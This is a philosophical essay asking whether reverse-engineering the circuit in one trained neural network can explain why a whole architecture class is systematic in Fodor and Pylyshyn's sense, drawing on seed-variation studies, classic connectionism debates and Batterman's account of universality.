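# Explaining one trained network and explaining an architecture class

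## The question and the terms it needs

Systematicity is the fact that the ability to think or process one item comes with the ability to handle its structural variants. For example, nobody seems able to think that John loves Mary without also being able to think that Mary loves John. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn named this pattern in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They held that it is not an accident, that its explanation has to come from the way the mind is built, and that the neural networks of their day could not supply one. Networks have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have learned to trace how a trained network arrives at an answer. It is still unsettled whether this tracing provides the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

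Suppose an engineer trains a network on sentences that include "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", and the network then answers questions about "Mary loves John" correctly. A researcher opens it up and finds the circuit responsible, the subset of the network's parts and connections that keeps track of who loves whom. When she switches the circuit off, the network can no longer answer these questions. The question is whether she has explained why networks of this kind are systematic, or only why this one is. If the engineer had trained the network again from different starting numbers, the second network might have solved the task in another way, or failed at it, and nothing in the first network rules that out.

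### One recipe, many networks

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it and passes on some function of the sum. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens, weakens or reverses the activity passing along it. What a network has learned is stored only in its weights.

A network's weights start out random, and training, rather than an engineer, determines their final values. The network receives an example, such as the opening words of a sentence, and produces an answer, such as a guess at the next word. A formula called the loss scores how wrong the answer was, and a learning rule then shifts every weight a little. Under gradient descent, the simplest common rule, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, and η is a small step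 size. The process then repeats with the next examples. The smallest model in Pythia, a family of language models built for research, has about 14 million weights and goes through 143,000 updates, each on 1,024 stretches of text.

The engineer picks a training recipe: the layout of the network, the learning rule, the training data and the method for drawing the starting weights. The recipe leaves the specific starting weights to chance, and usually also the order of the training examples. A computer produces both with a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed, so running the same recipe with two seeds gives two different trained networks.

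How much two networks trained from the same recipe differ depends on what one measures. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new networks at each of five sizes from the Pythia recipe, changing only the seed. With the original, that made ten networks per size. Scores on multiple-choice tests were similar within each size, except for two networks at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. Networks of the same size agreed far less on individual questions, ending up at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is identical answers. Networks this small probably guess at many of the questions, so some of that disagreement may be noise rather than a stable difference in how they work.

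Training sometimes fails because of the random seed alone. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in the seed, which sets the starting weights and data order. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, ended between 19.0 and 19.7 for five of the models and at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5 for the other three.

The closest real case to John and Mary is an older study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). McCoy and colleagues took BERT, an early language model already trained on general text, and trained 100 copies of it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new sentence pairs of the kind used in training, every copy scored between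 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies were then tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and guessing would have given 50%. None of the copies had mastered the swap, but their scores on it varied widely even though their ordinary test scores were nearly the same.

McCoy and colleagues ran the experiment to find out whether such successes and failures came from the architecture or from luck in the initial weights. They needed more than one copy of the network to tell. They suspect that training can end at many equally good sets of weights, and that a network with few built-in preferences can reach any of them.

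### Two senses of "architecture"

McCoy and colleagues use "architecture" the way engineers do. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook list what programmers typically settle before training: the number of layers, the number of units in each, the function each unit applies, which units connect to which, the loss, and the learning algorithm. The layout of layers, units and connections is the network architecture. It helps to keep the learning rule separate, since an engineer can train one layout under several rules. Kästner and Crook contrast everything on their list with the structure that emerges during training, which is what they want explanations to uncover.

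Fodor and Pylyshyn, by contrast, define a cognitive architecture as the set of basic operations, resources and principles that apply to a mind's representational states, the states that stand for things in the world. They compare it to what a computer's user manual contains. A manual for a programming language describes the data types and what one can do with them, but not transistors. Similarly, a cognitive architecture comprises the fixed kinds of representation and process that a mind has at the cognitive level, whatever neurons or chips carry them out.

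A system's cognitive architecture and the device that implements it can vary independently. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a network of simple units could implement a symbol-processing mind, and that a very different kind of device could implement a connectionist one. The transformer is the network layout behind today's large language models, so the sentence "transformers are systematic because of their architecture" has two readings. It can mean that the layout makes systematic networks likely or certain, whatever weights training produces. It can also mean that a trained transformer has come to use representations and processes that make it systematic, which the same layout with different weights might not use. Evidence for the second claim is not by itself evidence for the first. The two are easy to confuse because both uses of "architecture" are standard. Russin, Williams and colleagues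 (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, write of "classical cognitive architectures" and "the transformer architecture" in a single chapter, and each phrase is clear in context.

An architecture class, in the engineers' sense, is all the networks that one network architecture and learning rule can produce. It is far wider than the output of one recipe. The ten Pythia networks of each size all learned from the same collection of English documents, but their architecture class also includes the networks that the same architecture would have produced if trained on chess games, or on a text that never describes Mary as loving anyone.

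### Systematicity and two views of the mind

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate what systematicity rules out by describing someone who learns a language from a phrase book. This person could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they can memorise any entry without the others. Native speakers are never in that position. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, say that someone understands "John saw Mary" if and only if they understand "Mary saw John". Vocabulary is not systematic in this way, since a speaker can know "cat" without ever having met "deciduous conifer".

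The same goes for thought. A punctate mind is an imagined mind that can think that a stands in relation R to b (aRb) but not that b stands in relation R to a (bRa). Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that no people have such minds, and they were prepared to bet that hardly any animals do either. An animal with a punctate mind could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

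*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes between behaving systematically and having systematic representations in machine learning. For example, a tourist whose phrase book happens to contain both sentences about the cats will do as well on that pair as a native speaker.

On the classical view of the mind, thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a digital computer. Complex representations literally contain simpler ones as parts, and their meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. The thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John have the same parts in a different arrangement. Mental processes respond to the form of a representation. For example, a rule of inference might take anything of the form P&Q and write down P, however long P is. Classical theorists also hold that the parts have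 physical counterparts in the brain, and that these counterparts cause what the system does.

On the connectionist view, thinking is the spread of activity through a network. Content belongs to nodes, which may be single units or patterns across many units. The basic relation between nodes is causal, in that one excites or inhibits another. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". The machine infers A from A&B, but "A" is part of the label and not of the node. Training sets such connections according to the statistics of the training data. Russin and colleagues describe connectionists as wanting to see how much behaviour they could account for without building in rules, variables or symbols, and hoping that useful representations would emerge from learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing their opponents, and their description doesn't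 fit every connectionist. Paul Smolensky, for example, designed networks whose patterns of activity do have something like parts.

### Taking a trained network apart

Reverse engineering a network means using analysis and intervention to find the internal steps that produce a behaviour. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Every weight can be inspected, but there are millions of them, with no labels to explain what they do.

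Much of this work concerns transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds the result of its computation back in. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. It does no computing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel. Because layers only add to it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

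The network also moves information between positions, using attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information a position needs, the key represents the information it contains, and the value is the information it sends. The head compares the query at position i with the key at every position j by computing q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub>/√d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key. The softmax function turns the results into shares that add up to 1. Position i then receives the sum of the values from all positions, each multiplied by its share.

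Suppose the text is "Mary loves John. Who is loved?" A head at the final position might have a query that amounts to "which name is the object?". The key at "John" matches it, and the value carries "John" to the final position, where the network has to answer. Training produces such queries, without a programmer writing them, by finding whatever matrices lower the loss. A researcher describes them in English afterwards and may get it wrong. Most transformers also have MLP layers between the attention layers. These are blocks of ordinary units that work on each position separately. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLP layers.

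Researchers check a gloss by intervening on the network. One way is ablation, which removes a part, often by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) trained a small transformer to work out invented symbol rules from a few examples. They suspected that one head passed on each symbol's position in the question. In the intact network, the next head's outputs formed separate clusters by position. When they ablated the suspected head and another that did a similar job, the clusters disappeared. Removing both was sensible because a part can look unimportant when ablated alone if another part does the same job.

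Patching replaces an activation, the output of some part of the network on a particular input, with one from another run, where a run is a single pass of an input through the trained network. In the example of John and Mary, a researcher could record a head's output on "John loves Mary" and insert it while the network processes "Mary loves John". If the answer to "Who is loved?" changes from John to Mary, that head's output carries information about who is loved, which an ablation alone would not have shown. Tang and colleagues used a more selective version called path patching. To find which earlier heads supply the keys that a late head uses to find the right answer, they froze the late head's queries at their values from a normal run, ablated all the heads in the network's first half except one, and measured how often the late head still attended to the right token. Repeating this for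 each of those earlier heads pointed to two main suppliers.

All these interventions act on one finished set of weights. Researchers identify a head by its layer and number, but there is no obvious reason why a network trained from another seed would perform the same function in the same head, or in a single head at all. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes attention heads that seem to help settle which meaning an ambiguous word has, found mainly in one Pythia model of 14 million weights and one of 410 million. The paper calls it an open question whether the finding would hold for other seeds, and therefore extends the analysis to nine seeds of the smaller model, at 154 points in the training of each, to see whether such heads arise at similar times and in similar places.

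## What the demand for an explanation of systematicity asks for

Readers have never agreed on what Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for, and the answer determines whether tracing the circuit in one network would provide it. Some took them to claim that no neural network could be systematic. Much of their text supports a different claim, that being a neural network does not by itself make a mind systematic, which a single systematic network does not refute.

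### The argument of 1988

The traditional argument that mental representations have structure appealed to productivity, people's supposed ability to understand endlessly many sentences. A connectionist can reject that premise, since nobody lives long enough to understand more than a finite number. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore start from the weaker premise that people's ability to understand sentences is systematic, which they think no one can plausibly deny.

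Within language, grammar accounts for the pattern. Suppose that an English sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, in that order, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Then if "John loves the girl" is a sentence, so are "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Anyone who has mastered the rule can use all four. If sentences had no parts, there would be no more reason to expect these abilities to go together than to expect everyone who knows the word "rabbit" to know "tree".

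Fodor and Pylyshyn then apply the same reasoning to thought. They assume, and say connectionists do too, that thinking something involves being in a state that represents it. If everyone who can be in the state for "John loves the girl" can also be in the state for "the girl loves John", the two states must be related. The obvious explanation is that they have the same parts, and that each part means roughly the same thing in both. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that no other explanation seems to be available. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a good rival explanation would weaken it even if the observations behind it were all correct.

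As Fodor and Pylyshyn describe them, connectionist networks cannot use this explanation because their nodes have no parts. In one of their examples, a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a network uses features such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient" to represent that John loves the girl. A network with the feature "John-agent" need not have the feature "John-patient", because only their labels have "John" in common. The same problem arises with inference. A connectionist can build a network that infers P both from P&Q and from P&Q&R. But a connectionist can just as well build one that draws such inferences from premises with one, three or five parts and never from those with two, four or six, or one that draws them only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionism treats a mind's representations as a list, which can include or omit any item.

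A connectionist could postulate that every network in a living creature that has a node for aRb also has one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn reject this response because it only restates what they want explained. They ask for a mechanism that enforces the pattern, an account of "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds". They add that classical architecture is the only mechanism known to enforce it.

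### Possible and necessary

Paul Smolensky replied with a network design that gives patterns of activity something like parts. Guarini (1996) explains the design in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. Each thing (a "filler") has its own vector, and so does each role it can play. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives their tensor product. It then adds the products for all the roles.

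In a small example that leaves out the verb, John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover's role is (1, 1) and the beloved's role is (1, −1). John as lover becomes (1, 1, 2, 2) and Mary as beloved becomes (3, −3, 1, −1), so "John loves Mary" is their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1). "Mary loves John" is (4, 2, 3, −1). John's vector does not appear as a separate piece in either sum, but the network can recover the lover by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (1, 2), which is John, for "John loves Mary" and (3, 1), which is Mary, for "Mary loves John".

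Guarini quotes a passage from *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990) in which Fodor and McLaughlin allow that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa. They object that the architecture equally permits him to wire one that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent zSq, or *The Last of the Mohicans*.

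An explanation must now show how systematicity could be necessary given the architecture, not just that a connectionist mind could be systematic. Fodor and McLaughlin hold that it is a law of nature that no one can think aRb without being able to think bRa. On the classical picture, they say, a mind cannot produce the representation of aRb without producing representations of a, R and b, because these are literally parts of it. A mind that meets the conditions for aRb has therefore already met the conditions for bRa. If an engineer can wire an architecture to be systematic or not, the architecture is, in their word, "indifferent" to systematicity.

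### A language with four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas reduce the problem to a toy case in which every mind speaks a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "saw", the minds can say that Ann saw herself, that Ann saw Bill, that Bill saw Ann and that Bill saw himself. The simplest way to build such a mind is probably with a lookup table that lists each sentence as a whole. The table doesn't have to represent the fact that aRb and bRa involve the same two people.

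A mind with this table behaves systematically on all four sentences. But deleting the entry for bRa leaves a valid table with three entries. Four possible entries allow 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 tables, counting the empty one, and knowing that a mind uses a table gives us no reason to expect the full one. Suppose instead that a mind has a stock of names and a single rule, that xRy is a sentence for any names x and y in the stock. Such a mind can have only four repertoires: nothing if it has no names, aRa if it has only a, bRb if it has only b, and all four sentences if it has both. No stock of names yields aRb without bRa. The difference grows quickly with the vocabulary. Ten names make 100 sentences, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible tables but only 1,024 possible stocks of names.

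So if every one of these minds has all four sentences, the rule explains why and the table does not. This is what Goodale and Mascarenhas mean when they say that a list does not explain its own completeness. They do not infer that the minds must contain a rule. A table may well be the most efficient implementation for so small a language, and all of the minds might use one. In that case, someone who examined one mind and found the table would have described its mechanism correctly and completely, but would still not know why none of the other minds is missing a sentence.

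The reason could also come from outside the minds. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, imagines an insect-like creature with four thoughts: warm food is near, cold food is near, warm water is near, and cold water is near. Each thought has its own node. The architecture doesn't explain why every such creature has all four nodes, but evolution might, if the nodes are innate. Lormand doubts that the same answer works for people, because they have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person and are not all innate. Evolution could still explain human systematicity indirectly, by producing a cognitive architecture that guarantees it, but we would still need to know which architectures do.

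Goodale and Mascarenhas say only that classical systems are systematic "by default", because one can contrive a classical system that isn't. Its grammar might put Ann in a category of her own and let only members of that category introduce people to each other. The system could then represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but not that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. Such a grammar is strictly more complicated than the ordinary one, and a theorist would have to give some reason for the complication. The claim is weaker than Fodor and McLaughlin's talk of laws suggests, because it is only about how the kinds of theory compare in what they lead one to expect without special additions.

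### Chalmers's objection and the quantifiers

David Chalmers (1993) argues in *Connectionism and compositionality* that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument refutes itself. He takes its conclusion to be that connectionist networks cannot have a compositional semantics, in which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts, unless they implement a classical system. But he finds no step in their reasoning that exempts networks that do implement one. If the reasoning is sound as it stands, it proves that no network has a compositional semantics, which is false. He compares them to a scientist who proves that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when reminded of Earth, says she meant only the other planets.

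Chalmers also puts the point in terms of sets. Let C be all connectionist networks, L those in which each concept has a single node to itself, IMP those that implement classical systems, and FP those without a compositional semantics. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to show that FP = C − IMP. According to Chalmers, they have shown at most that L ⊆ FP ⊆ C − IMP, which leaves open how many networks outside L lack a compositional semantics.

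He thinks the mistake is in moving from single nodes to distributed representations, which are patterns of activity across many units. If "John", "loves" and "the girl" each have a fixed node, switching on all three gives the same state whoever loves whom. A distributed network can represent John with different patterns depending on his role in the sentence. In a network that Jeffrey Elman trained, for example, the state for "Mary hit John" is quite different from the state for "John hit Mary". Lormand, who defends the original argument against several critics, agrees that it is weak at the step to distributed networks, which Fodor and Pylyshyn make in a single sentence of a footnote.

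The usual reply to Chalmers is that the claim concerned what the class of networks requires, whereas he shows what some of its members can do. Goodale and Mascarenhas say outright that the debate was never about whether a neural network can behave systematically. Let C include every network that someone could build, and let Sys(N) mean that network N is systematic. Chalmers's examples refute the claim

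∀N ∈ C: ¬Sys(N), or "no network in the class is systematic".

A single systematic network is enough to do that. Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint is

∃N ∈ C: ¬Sys(N), or "some network in the class is not systematic".

No number of systematic networks can refute this, since systematic and unsystematic networks can belong to the same class. To meet the complaint one would need some condition A, such as having a certain architecture, for which

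□∀N: A(N) → Sys(N)

holds, where □ means "necessarily": any network that meets the condition has to be systematic.

On systematicity, the 1988 paper supports the reply. Fodor and Pylyshyn say explicitly that a connectionist can model a mind whose inferences have no gaps, and that one could follow a policy of always building aRb nodes and bRa nodes together. They object that the architecture also allows the gaps. They are less careful on compositionality. They write that connectionists cannot acknowledge the facts because they are committed to representations without the necessary structure. That sounds like a claim about every network, and Chalmers's objection has force against it. He also concedes that being able to represent John by different patterns in different roles allows a network to have a compositional semantics but does not guarantee it, and for trained networks this concession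 matters more than the objection.

Much then depends on which class C is. Guarini complains that Fodor and McLaughlin leave "connectionist architecture" poorly defined. If the term covers any non-classical system that runs on many simple units in parallel, then the class is neutral about systematicity, but little follows from that. The class of tensor product networks is not neutral, because given vectors for a, R and b and a set of roles, the multiplication and addition that define these networks make bRa available whenever aRb is. This seems right, and it shows that a condition A need not be classical in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. But Smolensky obtained the guarantee by designing the binding operation into the network, whereas most engineers who train a transformer design in no such operation and rely on training to produce a way to distinguish the lover from the beloved.

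### Three readings of the demand

The remaining question is what condition A may include. Three answers have some support in the texts, and they would require very different work from anyone studying trained networks.

On the strictest reading, systematicity must follow from the architecture alone. The best evidence for this reading is Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that Smolensky's architecture would permit another wiring. Fodor and Pylyshyn also say that, for a classicist, the relation in meaning between systematically related thoughts is an "architectural" property of minds, which must hold if classical theory is right about mental representations. If "architecture" here means the layout of a network before training, ordinary networks fail, because an engineer could train the same layout to answer correctly about "John loves Mary" and wrongly about "Mary loves John".

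A developmental reading also includes the learning rule and normal experience in the condition. This fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's closing demand in 1988 for an explanation of how nature produces only systematic minds. They speak there of biologically instantiated networks, and they say that the missing mechanism would presumably be something over and above what connectionism posits. A learning process that reliably ended in systematic networks could be such a mechanism. Learning also matters elsewhere in their argument. Their phrase-book speaker differs from a native one in how she learned the language, and in a footnote they cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never treat noun phrases as having one structure in subject position and another in object position. They do not spell out what experience a connectionist may assume. It should not include every structural variant, because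 then someone who had memorised the whole phrase book would meet the condition.

On the weakest reading, an explanation need only identify the mechanism in each systematic mind. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, condenses a later definition by Brian McLaughlin that fits this reading. An agent is systematic exactly when its cognitive architecture causally ensures that it can think or understand aRb if and only if it can think or understand bRa. One agent can meet this condition regardless of how many others do. The classical explanation can also be given one mind at a time, since it holds that a person is systematic because her two thoughts share their parts. Even on this reading, a complete lookup table would fail, because nothing in the table ensures that it contains bRa when it contains aRb, while a circuit that binds any name to any role might pass.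 But the reading fits badly with the closing demand of the 1988 paper, where Fodor and Pylyshyn say that agreeing that all minds are systematic is not enough.

For human beings, the architecture-only and mechanism readings amount to nearly the same demand. Fodor and Pylyshyn take the cognitive architecture to be the same in everyone, so an account of how it works in one person applies to all. The readings differ for trained networks, because training determines much of what would count as the cognitive architecture. Suppose a researcher finds that a trained transformer binds names to roles in a way that works for any name. Systematicity may then follow from that network's cognitive architecture, as the mechanism reading requires. But this finding would not explain why training produced that cognitive architecture, or establish whether training from another seed would produce it again. The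 uneven scores of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies on swapped sentences show that it might not.

The developmental reading seems the fairest for trained networks. Under the architecture-only reading, an untrained layout would have to guarantee systematicity by itself, though nobody has shown that an infant's brain does so without experience. The mechanism reading leaves out the claim about all minds, which gave the original argument its force.

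### Whether the demand is fair

Hadley attacks the idea that classical minds are systematic by natural necessity while connectionist ones are systematic only by luck. He grants that a classical system can't produce the symbol for aRb without producing "a", "R" and "b", but he questions whether this ensures that the system can think bRa. The system also needs an algorithm to put the parts together in the other order, so whatever necessity a classical system has depends on background algorithms.

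Hadley also argues that if classicists may assume suitable algorithms, connectionists may assume suitable weights. With those weights, a network's representations and processes cause it to be systematic in exactly the same sense as a classical system's do. Natural selection could have produced either. The simplicity of the rules of logic is not evidence that a law of nature forces brains to use them. Hadley therefore finds no relevant asymmetry between the two kinds of architecture.

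Hadley is right that the necessity is conditional for both classical and connectionist architectures. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that structure-sensitive processes are part of what makes an architecture classical, while a particular set of weights is not part of what makes an architecture connectionist. But a connectionist can also define an architecture more narrowly, as Guarini does for tensor products. The remaining dispute is largely about which facts belong to the architecture and which are extra. Definitions cannot settle this for trained networks, because training sets the weights, and one can ask how reliably it produces a systematic network. Kenneth Aizawa has argued that classical theories also need extra assumptions to explain systematicity.

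Other critics deny that there is a law to explain. The philosopher Kent Johnson doubts that either language or thought is systematic in the sense the argument needs. The pattern is less clear in examples other than those about John and Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves call it uncertain how systematic natural languages are, and they point to idioms. Knowing that "kicked the bucket" means "died" doesn't help someone understand "kicked over the bucket". Hadley finds it far from clear that everyone who can believe that Kim sees a tree can also believe that a tree sees Kim. He therefore restricts the claim to thinking and understanding, since one can at least imagine a cartoon in which a tree sees Kim. He also cites evidence that children are only partly systematic in the early stages of learning a language, which bears directly on whether there is a law without exceptions.

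Some philosophers object that thought is systematic by definition, so psychology has nothing to explain. On their view, if someone couldn't think that John loves Mary, we would refuse to say that she thinks that Mary loves John. Lormand answers by introducing "pseudothoughts", states exactly like thoughts except that they lack the systematic connections. Under that definition these states aren't thoughts, but that doesn't explain why we never meet people who have pseudothoughts instead of thoughts.

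McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, returned to the dispute almost twenty years after his paper with Fodor. He notes that some critics had replied that thought isn't systematic, and others that they didn't understand the claim that it is. He defends the challenge to connectionism by spelling out the notion of systematicity to make clear that thought has this property. He does not assess the attempts to meet the challenge. If thought is systematic, connectionism must explain its systematicity to be an adequate alternative to the language of thought, the hypothesis that mental representations have a sentence-like structure.

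This defence doesn't require that every rearrangement of every sentence make sense. If people can handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" but are less reliable with idioms and trees, a theory has to explain both facts, and one that guaranteed perfect systematicity would predict more systematicity than people show. Hadley reports that some connectionists made this complaint about classical explanations. Partial systematicity is still a pattern across minds, since people who know English can all handle both sentences about John and Mary.

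## Explaining one case and explaining a pattern across cases

When people ask why a pattern occurs, they may want to know why it occurred in one case, or why it recurs across cases that differ in detail. The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman draws this distinction in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) and argues that a complete answer about one case can leave the pattern unexplained. If that also holds for neural networks, a researcher could know everything about the circuit that tracks who loves whom in one network and still not know why other networks are systematic.

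### Two why-questions

In *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, Cohnitz discusses the chaos game, one of Batterman's illustrations. A player numbers the corners of a triangle 1, 2 and 3 and starts at one of them. She rolls a three-sided die, draws a dot halfway between her position and the corner with that number, moves to the new dot and rolls again. After thousands of rolls, the dots form a Sierpinski triangle, which has a triangular hole in the middle, a smaller hole in each of the three remaining parts, and so on. Different rolls put the dots in different places, but practically every long game produces this figure.

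One could explain a finished drawing roll by roll. The throw and the laws of mechanics explain why the die landed on 3, and the rules of the game explain where the dot went. Thousands of such explanations would account for every dot, but not for why another player, whose die landed differently, got the same figure. Batterman explains this with the strong law of large numbers, a theorem about long series of independent trials, which he uses to show that independent rolls produce the figure with probability one. A player who starts at corner 1 and rolls only 1s never leaves that corner, but all such exceptions together have probability zero.

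Cohnitz objects that Batterman's explanation, written out as a formal argument, only concludes that one particular game will produce the figure, which would make it a shorter explanation of a single drawing. But its premises, that the rolls are independent and that the player follows the rules, hold for every game. The same argument therefore works for all of them, while the roll-by-roll explanation needs a new derivation for each game.

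Training a network is similar in some ways. The recipe corresponds to the rules of the game, and the random choices that the seed fixes correspond to the rolls. A complete record of one training run would be like the list of rolls. A circuit, by contrast, describes how the finished network works and leaves out how training produced it.

Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), explains why such questions differ. Asking why something happened means asking why it happened rather than certain alternatives, which he calls the contrast class. His best-known example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else. Van Fraassen (1980), who defines an explanation as an answer to a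 why-question, also treats the contrast as part of the question.

Suppose someone asks why a network answers correctly about "Mary loves John". The circuit is a good answer if she wants to know why the network is right with the circuit on and wrong with it switched off, but not if she wants to know why this network is right when one trained from another seed might be wrong.

In another of Garfinkel's examples, a teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it because her essay is excellent. One could explain each student's grade by describing that student's essay. Together, these explanations would still not explain why there was only one A, because the teacher would have given only one even if several students had written as well as Mary.

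Hilary Putnam's example of a peg and a board suggests that looking at one case can sometimes be enough to explain a pattern across cases. A board has a square hole and a round hole, each one inch wide. A square peg 15/16 of an inch wide fits through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, one could derive this from the positions and forces of all the atoms, but Putnam thinks that would be a terrible explanation, if it is one at all. A better explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is longer than the round hole is wide. The same explanation works for pegs of wood or steel.

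In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross discusses Elliott Sober's reply that the level of detail one prefers is a matter of taste. That is plausible when explaining how a single peg behaves, but an explanation of why wooden and steel pegs behave alike has to leave out what distinguishes wood from steel.

### Universality in physics and in interpretability

Batterman's main examples come from the physics of phase transitions. When a magnet is heated, its magnetisation shrinks and vanishes at a critical temperature T<sub>c</sub>. Just below that temperature it is proportional to (T<sub>c</sub> − T)<sup>β</sup>, where β is a number called a critical exponent. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes in the same way at the liquid's critical point. For many fluids and some magnets β has the same value, about one third, although molecules in a fluid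 have little in common with atoms in a magnet. Physicists call this kind of agreement between different systems "universality".

Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, breaks the physicists' explanation into three steps. They start with a Hamiltonian, a function that describes how the components of the material interact. They then repeatedly apply a transformation that describes the same material at a larger scale, with fewer interacting components. If the Hamiltonians of two materials end up at the same fixed point, the materials have the same critical exponents. The procedure shows which features affect the exponents, such as the number of spatial dimensions, and that most molecular details do not.

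In interpretability research, universality is the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features, circuits or algorithms. This is almost the opposite of universality in physics, which physicists find remarkable because systems with different components behave in the same way. If a hundred networks were all systematic but each used a different circuit, this would count against universality in the interpretability sense but be a good example of it in Batterman's sense.

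Philosophers disagree about how to explain universality in Batterman's sense. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that an explanation must show why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, and that listing their common features does not show this. *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2022) replies that their account risks becoming an appeal to common features itself. Franklin (2020), in *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?*, argues that the underlying properties of different materials can reductively explain why they all conduct electricity. Whoever is right, the explanation needs facts about the whole class, because it has to establish that the other systems share a feature or that changing a detail makes no difference.

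### The argument against relying on one network

The case against treating one reverse-engineered network as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn can be put as follows:

1. They demand an explanation of why minds or networks of a certain kind are systematic.
2. Explaining why one member of a kind shows a pattern does not explain why the kind shows it.
3. Reverse engineering a trained network explains only why that network is systematic.
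4. What researchers find in that network leaves open what they would find in others of its kind.

So reverse engineering one network does not meet the demand. The fourth premise is meant to rule out the reply that other networks are probably similar.

The premise that the demand for an explanation concerns a kind fits the closing pages of the 1988 paper, though someone who asks only for the mechanism in each systematic mind would reject it. The premise also assumes that the kind is systematic, and the BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues were not. For many training recipes, the fact to explain is probably a proportion. If 70% of the trained networks are systematic, for example, an explanation would also have to cover the other 30%. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted systematicity to be necessary, but a high proportion would also be worth explaining.

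The chaos game supports the premise that explaining one member doesn't explain the kind, but the peg is an exception. The premise holds when an explanation mentions something that varies between members, such as a sequence of rolls, but not when it mentions only what they all share. Anyone who understands why one rigid peg of that size doesn't fit through the round hole understands why no other such peg does.

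Reverse engineering one network can help explain others. A description in terms of particular heads may not fit the next network, but researchers can also describe a circuit more abstractly. Any network that stores each name with its role, and can look up a name by its role, can handle both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", even if nobody has trained that network yet. Researchers cannot tell from this description how many networks have the mechanism.

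Sometimes the network architecture explains part of a pattern across cases. In a transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. So any transformer that reads "Mary loves John. Who is loved?" and uses the first sentence to answer must have attention heads that carry information forward from it. We know this from the architecture, without examining any trained network, but it is also true of transformers that get the swapped sentence wrong.

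A finding about one network is some evidence about others, though it doesn't prove what they contain. If the only network anyone has examined contains a certain mechanism, that mechanism is more likely to be common than it seemed before.

### Generalising from one specimen

Probably the best reply to the argument is that biologists often generalise from very few specimens. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve impulse travels by studying the giant axon of the squid, and their account turned out to hold, with adjustments, for nerve cells in many other animals. Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study complex AI systems like organisms, by breaking an ability down into sub-functions, finding the parts responsible for each and manipulating those parts to test the result. If this method lets biologists draw conclusions about squid in general from one squid, perhaps it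 can also let interpretability researchers draw conclusions about an architecture class from one network.

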